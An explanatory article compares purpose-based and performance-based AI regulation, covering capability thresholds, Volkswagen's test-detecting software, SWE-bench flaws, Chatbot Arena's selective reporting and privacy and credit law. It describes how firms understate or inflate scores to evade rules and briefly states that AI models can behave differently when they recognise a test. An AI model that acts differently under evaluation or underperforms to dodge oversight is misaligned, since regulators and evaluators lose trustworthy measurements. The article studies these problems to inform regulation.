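# Regulating AI by permitted purpose or by measured performance

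## What purpose-based and performance-based rules are

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) with purpose-based or performance-based rules. A purpose-based rule is one whose application or outcome depends on what people use a system, or a set of data, for. A performance-based rule is one whose application or outcome depends on a measurement of how well a system works or what it can do. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a purpose-based rule that bans "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour or character, however accurate the scores are. Car brakes come under a performance-based rule because they have to pass a standard test, and Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think it reasonable to hold AI-assisted brakes to the same test. Privacy law, medical device law and the newer rules for the most capable AI models all combine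 the two kinds, in different proportions.

### One product under two rules

Suppose a company sells employers a program that tracks small facial movements in a video interview and labels the applicant honest or dishonest. This example can show what each kind of rule requires people to do.

A legislature that regulates by purpose must decide whether employers may use software to judge applicants at all. Suppose a statute forbids employers to use software that infers honesty from a face. To apply it, an official needs evidence of use: the sales pages, the instructions, the contract, the employer's hiring procedure, and what recruiters do with the verdict. In EU law, the provider is the party that develops or markets an AI system, and the deployer is the party that uses it. Here the provider writes the sales pages and instructions, and the deployer, the employer, keeps the hiring records. *Regulating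 autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the party that puts the AI to work the "user" and keeps "deployer" for firms in the middle that adapt a model to a particular job. An inspector checks the paperwork against the practice, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains. If recruiters used the verdicts to choose staff, the employer must stop, however often the verdicts were right. The ban does not cover a drama school that uses the same program to coach actors.

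The provider can try to get around the rule by changing how it describes the product. It might rename the product "interview engagement analytics" and add small print against using it to judge honesty, while its sales staff still promise employers that it catches liars. This is a misdeclared purpose, meaning a stated purpose that differs from the real or promoted one and that a company gives to escape a rule. The inspector then mostly has to find out what the sales staff said.

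A legislature can also write a purpose-based rule as a closed list of permitted purposes and forbid any other use of the tool or the data. A use that nobody foresaw is then unlawful until the legislature adds it to the list, whereas a ban on particular purposes leaves it lawful by default.

A legislature that regulates by performance might leave the hiring question to employers and ban the sale of any honesty program that is right in fewer than 85 of every 100 verdicts. To show that a program complies, someone has to run it on recordings of people whose honesty is already known and count the correct verdicts. The provider will usually do this, since it owns the program and wants to sell it, but the statute could give the job to an independent laboratory. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proving compliance among the features that distinguish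 performance rules, along with how specific the required result is and how close it is to the regulator's real goal. The regulator can check the figure by reading the test report, repeating the test on recordings the provider has never seen, or tracking the program's verdicts after sale. Any employer may buy a program that passes, while a provider whose program fails has to improve it or give up selling it.

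Officials can apply the ban without finding out how accurate the program is, and they can apply the 85-in-100 rule without deciding whether a face is a fair basis for refusing someone a job. The figure of 85 doesn't show how many liars the program misses, how many honest people it accuses or how common lying is among the people tested.

### Minimum performance standards and capability thresholds

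The 85-in-100 rule is a minimum performance standard, a performance-based rule that requires a system to score high enough. A legislature might also worry about a program that works very well, because software that really could read honesty from a face would tempt police forces and governments to use it on people who never agreed to an examination. So it might demand a licence, security precautions and outside audits for any program that is right more than 90 times in 100. This kind of rule is a capability threshold, a performance-based rule that adds duties or limits once a system performs above a set level.

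Even if both rules used the same test and the same recordings, they would give the provider opposite incentives. Suppose the program is really right 80 times in 100. The minimum standard keeps it off the market, but a reported score of 86 would let the provider sell it. The provider can reach 86 without inventing the number, by picking recordings of clumsy liars, dropping hard cases, or tuning the program to the sort of recording in the official test. Now suppose a later version is right 93 times in 100. If the provider reports that score, it faces licensing and audits, but it can avoid both by reporting 89. It can get that result by choosing blurred recordings or testing a weaker version. Providers therefore gain by overstating performance under a minimum standard and understating it under a capability threshold, and a provider subject to both would want every result to fall between 85 and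 90.

Under a performance cap, a provider that reports a score of 89 to the regulator would still like to advertise 93, because employers pay more for a program that works. The advertisement would then be evidence against the report. A minimum standard does not create this conflict, because an exaggerated score satisfies both the regulator and the buyer.

Most of the writing on performance rules concerns minimum standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), which summarises a workshop for researchers and government officials, describes four ways regulators use performance. They can write it into the legal command, use it to decide where to send inspectors, treat it as the trigger for a different tier of rules, or judge their own programmes by it. A minimum standard is a legal command, while a capability threshold is closest to a trigger. In the trigger schemes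 the paper cites, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Highway Administration offered alternative requirements to firms that showed superior performance, so firms had a reason to look good. A capability threshold instead puts the heavier tier on the strongest performers, and this, rather than tiering itself, gives firms a reason to understate their performance.

### Where the two kinds fit among types of regulation

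Scholars of regulation usually sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output.

- A prescriptive standard, which they call technology-based, governs the acting. It might require the honesty program's maker to use a camera of a certain quality, or to train the program on recordings of applicants of every age.
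- A performance standard governs the output and leaves the method to the firm.
- Management-based regulation governs the planning. The maker would have to work out how the program could wrong an applicant, write down its precautions, monitor whether they work and revise them, with no figure to reach.

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 food safety rules for meat and poultry plants are an example of management-based regulation. Under the rules, each plant identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets limits for them and keeps records that inspectors may read.

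Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards are viable where government can measure outputs cheaply, and prescriptive standards where firms are similar and their technology is stable. In their view, the case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds. The 85-in-100 rule therefore depends on officials being able to find out, at a reasonable cost, how often the program is right.

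That assumption can fail in several ways. Coglianese finds that performance-based rules work badly, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, and all three are difficult with honesty. An applicant who exaggerates a job title may or may not count as a liar. In a real interview, the tester rarely knows the truth. After the sale, an employer seldom learns whether the people it turned away were honest.

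Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described four pitfalls of performance standards in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017): conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision. His example of fraud is Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. According to his essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, regulators caught the company only after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

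Tunnel vision can occur without dishonesty. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied by making containers that many adults could not open either. Some adults left the containers open, and the risk of poisoning rose. An honesty program could fail similarly by scoring 85 overall while misreading nearly everyone with facial paralysis.

Coglianese does not treat these failings as unique to performance standards, and rules about methods have their own problems. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a strict ban on racial variables in AI models. Developers could comply fully while their models continued to discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race.

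Coglianese and Crum put bans on particular uses, such as processing job applications, in the same class as mandatory levels of performance. They call both "guardrails", fixed limits that a regulator sets in advance, and they prefer "leashes", their word for management-based regulation. The distinction between purpose and performance applies to both guardrails and leashes, because purpose and performance can each decide whom a rule covers as well as what it demands. For example, a law might require every maker of hiring software to keep a risk management plan. The duty is management-based, but the law covers the maker because of the software's purpose, hiring. If the law required the same plan from every maker whose software exceeds a certain score, it would cover the maker because of a measurement. This is why the definitions at the start refer to a rule's application or its outcome.

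Labels don't reliably show which kind of rule a statute contains. The US National Academies, in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), found that some professionals use "performance-based regulation" to mean requirements to run a management programme. A rule is performance-based if a measured result has consequences for the regulated firm.

### How laws combine the two

Most real laws mix these types. The National Academies compared the safety rules for pipelines and offshore drilling in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway, and found that regulators in every country used commands about both means and ends, some narrow and some broad. A single command can cover both, for example by requiring an employer to supply protective equipment that passes a fire test. In AI, Reed and colleagues point to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for what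 is in effect a driving test for self-driving cars. The car's purpose, driving on roads, determines which test it takes.

The order of the steps affects both the test and how a provider might evade the law. If a legislature puts purpose first, it decides, for example, whether employers may judge honesty from a face, and requires a test only if they may. The test should then match that purpose by using job applicants in interviews, not travellers at a border. A provider trying to escape such a law gains most by misdeclaring the purpose, because that also avoids the test. If the legislature puts performance first, the law might cover only programs that are right more than 90% of the time, and then restrict how people may use them. A provider could escape this whole law, including the limits on use, by understating its program's score.

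Privacy law mostly starts from purpose. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act lets companies obtain a person's credit report only for the permissible purposes it lists. Medical device law starts from the intended purpose (in the United States, the intended use), which is the use the maker assigns to a product in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Regulators then judge the evidence of performance against that use.

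A general-purpose AI system can do many different tasks, so it has no single intended purpose to start from. A recruiter could give a chatbot an interview transcript and ask whether the applicant was lying, even though the provider never sold it for that. The European Commission organised its first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, around a system's intended purpose, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*. The final Act separately defines general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum think performance tests are also harder to apply to these systems because their uses vary so much.

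A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* also ties the label to the current state of the art, so a model can lose it when its competitors improve. Most rules for frontier models add duties above a set level of capability, or of a proxy for it such as the amount of computing used in training. Lawmakers still dispute whether to regulate models or their uses, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large developers instead.

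## How accuracy and capability figures come to be disputed or manipulated

To enforce the 85-in-100 rule for the honesty program, a tester has to decide what task the program must perform, collect recordings, establish which speakers lied, set the score above which the program calls someone a liar, and report a result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the evaluation of AI systems into similar parts, and includes a record of exactly which version the testers examined, with what settings and tools. Competent people can honestly disagree about each of these choices, and a firm with money at stake can make them in bad faith. An outsider who sees only the final percentage usually can't tell honest choices from dishonest ones.

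### The task and the measure

A legislature concerned about hiring wants to know whether a program can detect lies in job interviews. Testers can seldom check whether interview answers are true, so they might ask volunteers to lie about a picture instead. It is debatable whether this is a good substitute, and researchers have argued for decades over similar ones in polygraph testing. The provider may favour the picture test simply because its program does well on it. Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion, the quality a tester cares about, from the metric, the number that represents it. They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer judge whether the metric is appropriate.

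When a government publishes a capability threshold, firms can design products that stay under it, as they did with US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It set limits on a chip's processing performance and on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then brought out two models for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. According to Fortune (2023), their data transfer rate was below the 600 gigabytes a second at which the ban applied. Nvidia and other companies left peak processing performance unchanged, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023).

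Nvidia openly announced that the A800 met "the US government's clear test for reduced export control", according to TechHQ's *Nvidia and Chinese chip designers outfox the US chip ban*. The dispute was over whether the test measured what the government cared about, the ability to train AI models. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the chips as legal and reports that BIS believed they could be nearly as good for training as the banned ones.

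BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It explains in its summary that it dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and now restricts a chip that exceeds either of two limits, one on total processing performance and one on performance density, which relates computing power to the chip's size. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, a chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more, or if it is 1,600 or more and the density is at least 5.92. The density limit is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into one powerful system. BIS also requires companies to notify it before they export certain chips just under the limits, which should help it spot new workarounds early. But designers can aim just below any published limit, and BIS took a year to change this one.

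### The test sample

Once the task is settled, the tester needs examples that suit it. A provider and a critic may honestly disagree about whether recordings of students are good enough to test a program that will judge warehouse applicants. The risk of cheating rises when the provider knows the examples in advance, because it can then build a product that behaves differently on the test than in ordinary use.

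Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides with software that detected emissions tests. The standard US test runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers were designing a diesel engine for stricter limits in 2006 and realised that they couldn't meet them with an engine that enough customers would want. So they wrote software that recognised the published speed sequences. It kept the emission controls working during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount. In 2014 the engineers improved the detection by having the software read the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

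The road test that exposed Volkswagen involved only three diesel cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them along five Californian routes, on highways, in cities and in the mountains. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except in the mountains, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later publicly identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

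Both Volkswagens also passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory. One emitted 0.016 grams per kilometre there but averaged 0.26 grams, 16 times as much, on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The researchers had checked the cars and found no faults, and they had started each drive with a warm engine, which normally lowers emissions. Still, they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

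Cars can emit more on the road than in the laboratory for innocent reasons, and Volkswagen used this to hide its cheating. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators data and presentations that blamed the gap on mechanical and technical problems. The company agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. A week after the Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, it announced that its compliance checks would begin screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

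AI models can likewise behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

### The right answers

Ground truth is the set of correct answers a tester uses to mark a system. For the honesty program, it is a record of who lied, so the tester has to decide whether doubtful cases, such as the exaggerated job title, count as lies. Doctors have similar difficulty deciding which patients have sepsis, and this became one point in a dispute over a hospital alert system. Code seems easier to mark because a tester can run it and see whether it works.

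SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI programming, turned out to have bad answers even though its problems had been carefully selected. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the set of 500 problems in 2024. Each comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The AI model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a change that must pass a set of tests the model never sees. To choose the problems, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older set, and kept 500 without obvious defects.

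OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. The most common defect, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair and so rejected code that worked. One such test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description.

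About 82 of the problems, a sixth of the set, are defective. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the defective ones would therefore score around 84%. The best published score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so only about three of the 19 points between that score and 100% could measure skill.

OpenAI found a second fault, which raises scores. Models may have seen the answers in training, because the bug reports and their repairs are public and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI used one of its models to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

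A published score on this benchmark may therefore be too low because of the faulty tests and too high because of the leaked answers, and nobody can work out the net error from the score. If a law had used the benchmark, a firm that fell short of a minimum performance standard could reasonably have blamed the tests, and a firm that crossed a capability threshold could reasonably have said that its model had only memorised the answers. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, so it is not a neutral judge. But Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, now also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

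### Cut-offs and base rates

Suppose the tester has a good sample and knows who lied. The honesty program gives each applicant a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it flags a person as dishonest. Sensitivity is the share of true cases a test catches, here the share of dishonest applicants the program flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases a test clears, here the share of honest applicants the program does not flag.

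Now let an employer use a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are dishonest. The program flags 90 of the 100 dishonest people. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 people it flags, only 90 are dishonest, or about 8%. The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are dishonest = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

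The base rate is how common the thing is among the people tested, in this case 1%. The formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), which is again about 8%. The program itself can stay the same while this share changes enormously with the group of people it judges:

| Dishonest applicants among 10,000 | Dishonest people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dishonest | Accuracy of the program | Accuracy of a tool that flags nobody |
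|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8% | 90% | 99% |

Accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that are right. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are dishonest, a tool that flags nobody is right about the 9,900 honest ones and so is 99% accurate. It would easily pass the 85-in-100 rule despite being useless. A provider can also exploit the top row by testing the program on a sample in which half the speakers lie, then truthfully advertising that nine in ten of the people it flags are liars. For an employer whose applicants are nearly all honest, that share will be much closer to the bottom row.

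Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 99%. Among the same 10,000 applicants, the program now flags 60 dishonest people and 99 honest ones. The share of flagged people who are dishonest rises to 38%, but 40 dishonest applicants get through where 10 did before. People who agree on all these numbers may still disagree about which cut-off is better, because they disagree about how bad it is to refuse an honest person a job. A provider can choose a different cut-off for each audience, a low one to show how many dishonest people it catches and a high one to show how few honest people it flags.

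### What the provider reports

A firm can get a flattering figure from a fair test by taking it many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models where anyone can type in a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the period before it released its Llama 4 models.

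The votes include some luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues measured this by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so luck could easily explain the 17-point gap, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would still benefit from the higher one. If the margin is the usual 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

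Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers about how rarely its model appeared. Their interest is a reason to be cautious about the broader charge of favouritism, but it matters less for the experiment with identical copies, which any provider with access could repeat. The researchers also found that training a model on data from the leaderboard raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The organisers did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

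A firm under a capability threshold could run the same procedure backwards, submitting its model many times and reporting the lowest score.

Some firms advertise accuracy they have not adequately tested. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for either claim. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, though it claimed to have used millions of faces. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. According to the FTC,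 the company had trained or tuned the detector to work well only on academic writing.

Both companies settled, and the orders forbid them to make such claims without reliable evidence but don't require any particular level of accuracy. The FTC therefore doesn't have to decide how good the product should be, which is the hardest part of a performance rule. It only has to show that the advertised number lacked proper support. This approach does little against understatement, because a company that says nothing about what its system can do has made no claim for the FTC to test.

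### New York City's bias audits

A legislature might try to prevent such disputes and manipulation by requiring independent audits and publication of the results. New York City took this approach in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants.

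The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio under 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

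New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of the automated hiring tools it covers, but few published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one will need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered, and so whether the tool must be measured at all. The paper's title is its term for the result, which is that the public can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

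Employers also have a reason to answer no. A bad ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. This may also explain why almost all the ratios the students found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results could have kept them private.

The published audits have problems at nearly every step. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits for *Auditing the Audits*.

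- **Sample.** The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. Some auditors used invented test data, and some of those simply generated the applicants' scores at random.
- **Cut-off.** For tools that score applicants, the law counts how many in each group score above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, often elsewhere.
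- **Reporting.** In 54% of the audits at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the law's definition rules out, because auditors had chosen different comparison groups.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was also missing, which can have a large effect on the ratios. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people of unknown sex, and all were women. If it rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 150 women, or 27%. If it advanced them all, it advanced 90, or 60%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's 50% could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share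 fell to 28%.

The city's enforcement did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller audited it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the auditors phoned test complaints in to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

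### What independent testing repairs

The road test of the Volkswagens worked because the researchers used their own instrument on cars the company had not prepared, on routes its software could not recognise as a test. Independent testers of AI can similarly write new problems and keep them secret, test the version customers use, and publish every result. That would have prevented most of the trouble with leaked answers and private submissions. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently and to limit each provider's private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

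Independent testing is harder to arrange for AI than for cars. A university can get a car without asking the manufacturer, but a tester usually needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. Outsiders also can't check secret test material for faults. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks from organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process, including Chatbot Arena. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping test material secret brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few.

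Other faults would remain even if the tester were perfectly honest. A laboratory would have confirmed Nvidia's figures for the A800, since they were correct and the weakness was in the rule. An outside group that ran SWE-bench Verified before the audit would have marked the same working code as wrong. New York required independent auditors, but some of them still computed ratios from random numbers. A laboratory could measure the honesty program's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but to say whether a person the program flags is probably dishonest, it would also need to know what share of a given employer's applicants lie.

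## Limiting data to permitted purposes in privacy law

Privacy law can decide many cases without an accuracy figure. When an insurer wants a hospital's patient records, a regulator asks why the patients provided their information and whether the insurer's use fits that purpose. Most of the evidence is in documents such as consent forms, privacy notices and contracts. Organisations can also falsify these documents or word them vaguely, and some definitions in privacy law still depend on capability.

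### The compatibility test in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, includes purpose limitation among its basic principles. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must have a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose when it collects personal data, and it has to tell people what that purpose is. If it later wants to use the data for something else, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what it should consider:

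- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the people and the organisation
- the nature of the data, with particular care for sensitive kinds such as health records
- the possible consequences of the new use for the people concerned
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

An organisation can skip this test if the people concerned consent to the new use or a law specifically allows it. Article 5(2) makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complied, so missing records can count as evidence against it. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

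In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that records the voices of psychiatric patients to train a model that predicts conditions such as depression from speech. The patients volunteer for that purpose. Suppose an insurer then asks for the recordings and medical files, with names attached, to train a model that sets insurance prices.

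The link between treatment and pricing is weak. The patients spoke to a hospital they trusted, and the data concern their mental health. The new use could lead to higher premiums or refusals. The hospital could replace the names with codes, but the insurer would still be using the recordings to price policies. The reuse is almost certainly incompatible with the original purpose, and the hospital would need the patients' explicit consent. The insurer could not justify the plan by proving that its model was accurate, because an accurate model would still raise premiums for people who had sought help.

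The test does allow modest reuse. Digi, a Hungarian telecoms company, copied customer data into a test database while repairing a server fault in 2018 and kept the copy until a hacker reported it in 2019. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the company 100 million forints, about €248,000. In October 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that purpose limitation does not prevent a company from making such a copy to run tests and fix errors, if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Digi's mistake was keeping the copy longer than the repair required.

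A smaller case shows how little evidence a regulator may need. An architect had emailed a Belgian mayor about a couple's building plans. The day before the October 2018 local elections, the mayor replied to the email with a campaign message. The Belgian authority fined the mayor €2,000, and the emails were most of the evidence.

The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. This gives an insurer a reason to describe its pricing project as research on mental health. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. It defended the sharing as health research. The dispute was about what counts as health research, which an outsider can't settle without seeing the project's plans and results.

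### Two kinds of rule in the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but since 1970 it has had a strict purpose-based rule for one industry. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs consumer reporting agencies, which compile information about people and sell it to lenders, insurers and employers. The act's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described one company whose files on 45 million people recorded their drinking, marital quarrels and reputation. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint*, which opened a 2026 lawsuit about hiring software, recounts this history.

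Section 1681b of the Act lists the only permissible purposes for supplying a report. An agency may supply one for a decision about credit, insurance or employment, for example, or because the person has asked for it in writing. The agency must make its customers identify themselves and certify what they want the report for, and make a reasonable effort to verify what new customers tell it.

Section 1681e(b) concerns the quality of the report. An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This is the Act's nearest thing to a minimum performance standard, but it sets no score. A court looks at an individual's report and at the agency's methods, and doesn't ask what share of all the agency's reports are right. The two provisions require a claimant to prove different things:

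| | No permissible purpose (1681b) | Inaccurate report (1681e(b)) |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The defendant supplied or obtained a consumer report for a purpose outside the list | The report was false or seriously misleading, the agency's procedures were unreasonable, and the error caused harm |
| Main evidence | The customer's certificate, the agency's checks, and what the customer did with the report | The true facts about the person, and how the agency matched and checked its records |
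| Does a true report defeat the claim? | No | Yes |

Both claims also require fault. A claimant who proves negligence recovers actual losses. For a wilful violation, a claimant can instead recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving the size of any loss, a range that JD Supra's *Employment Law Update* also gives. In some federal circuits, once the claimant has proved an error, the agency must show that its procedures were reasonable.

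Fraudsters have got around purpose limits by lying about their purpose. In 2006 the data broker ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in civil penalties and $5 million to consumers after it sold the records of more than 163,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The FTC linked the sales to at least 800 cases of identity theft. It alleged that ChoicePoint had ignored obvious warning signs, such as customers giving a commercial mail drop as their business address. The case did not depend on whether the records were accurate, and accurate records would have been more useful to the thieves.

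The accuracy duty works well when someone can check the disputed fact. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the credit agency TransUnion had offered lenders an alert if a customer's first and last names resembled those on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without comparing dates of birth or anything else. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert. Showing that he was not on the list did not require an error rate. A jury awarded the 8,185 members of his class more than $60 million, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could sue over the accuracy of their files.

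Most accuracy disputes are more ordinary. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She accused three agencies of failing to reinvestigate properly, and an Illinois federal court refused to dismiss the case. The account statements should show whether the reported debt was accurate.

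### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A prediction about a person is harder to check than a record of a debt. Eightfold AI sells hiring software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. In January 2026 two Californian applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a state court on behalf of themselves and others. They argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its scores are consumer reports, and that it ignored the duties the FCRA places on such agencies. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, thinks this could be the first case to apply the FCRA to an AI tool in this way.

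The plaintiffs say Eightfold assembled information they had never put in their applications, such as social media profiles, location data and internet activity. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software could label an applicant a "team player" or "introvert" before any person had read the application. Much of the complaint's evidence is Eightfold's marketing, which advertises profiles of more than a billion people and data from career sites and résumé databases.

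The Act's definitions make this mainly a dispute about purpose. A consumer report is information from an agency that bears on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, and that someone uses, expects to use or collects, "in whole or in part," as a factor in deciding on credit, insurance or employment. Under the FCRA, an employer that gave the score a little weight would therefore still be using it for employment. New York's hiring law is narrower and covers only tools that the employer relies on heavily.

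According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold failed to get certificates in which employers promise to inform applicants, get their written permission and pause before rejecting them because of a report. This claim depends on whether employers signed the certificates, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores are wrong or biased.

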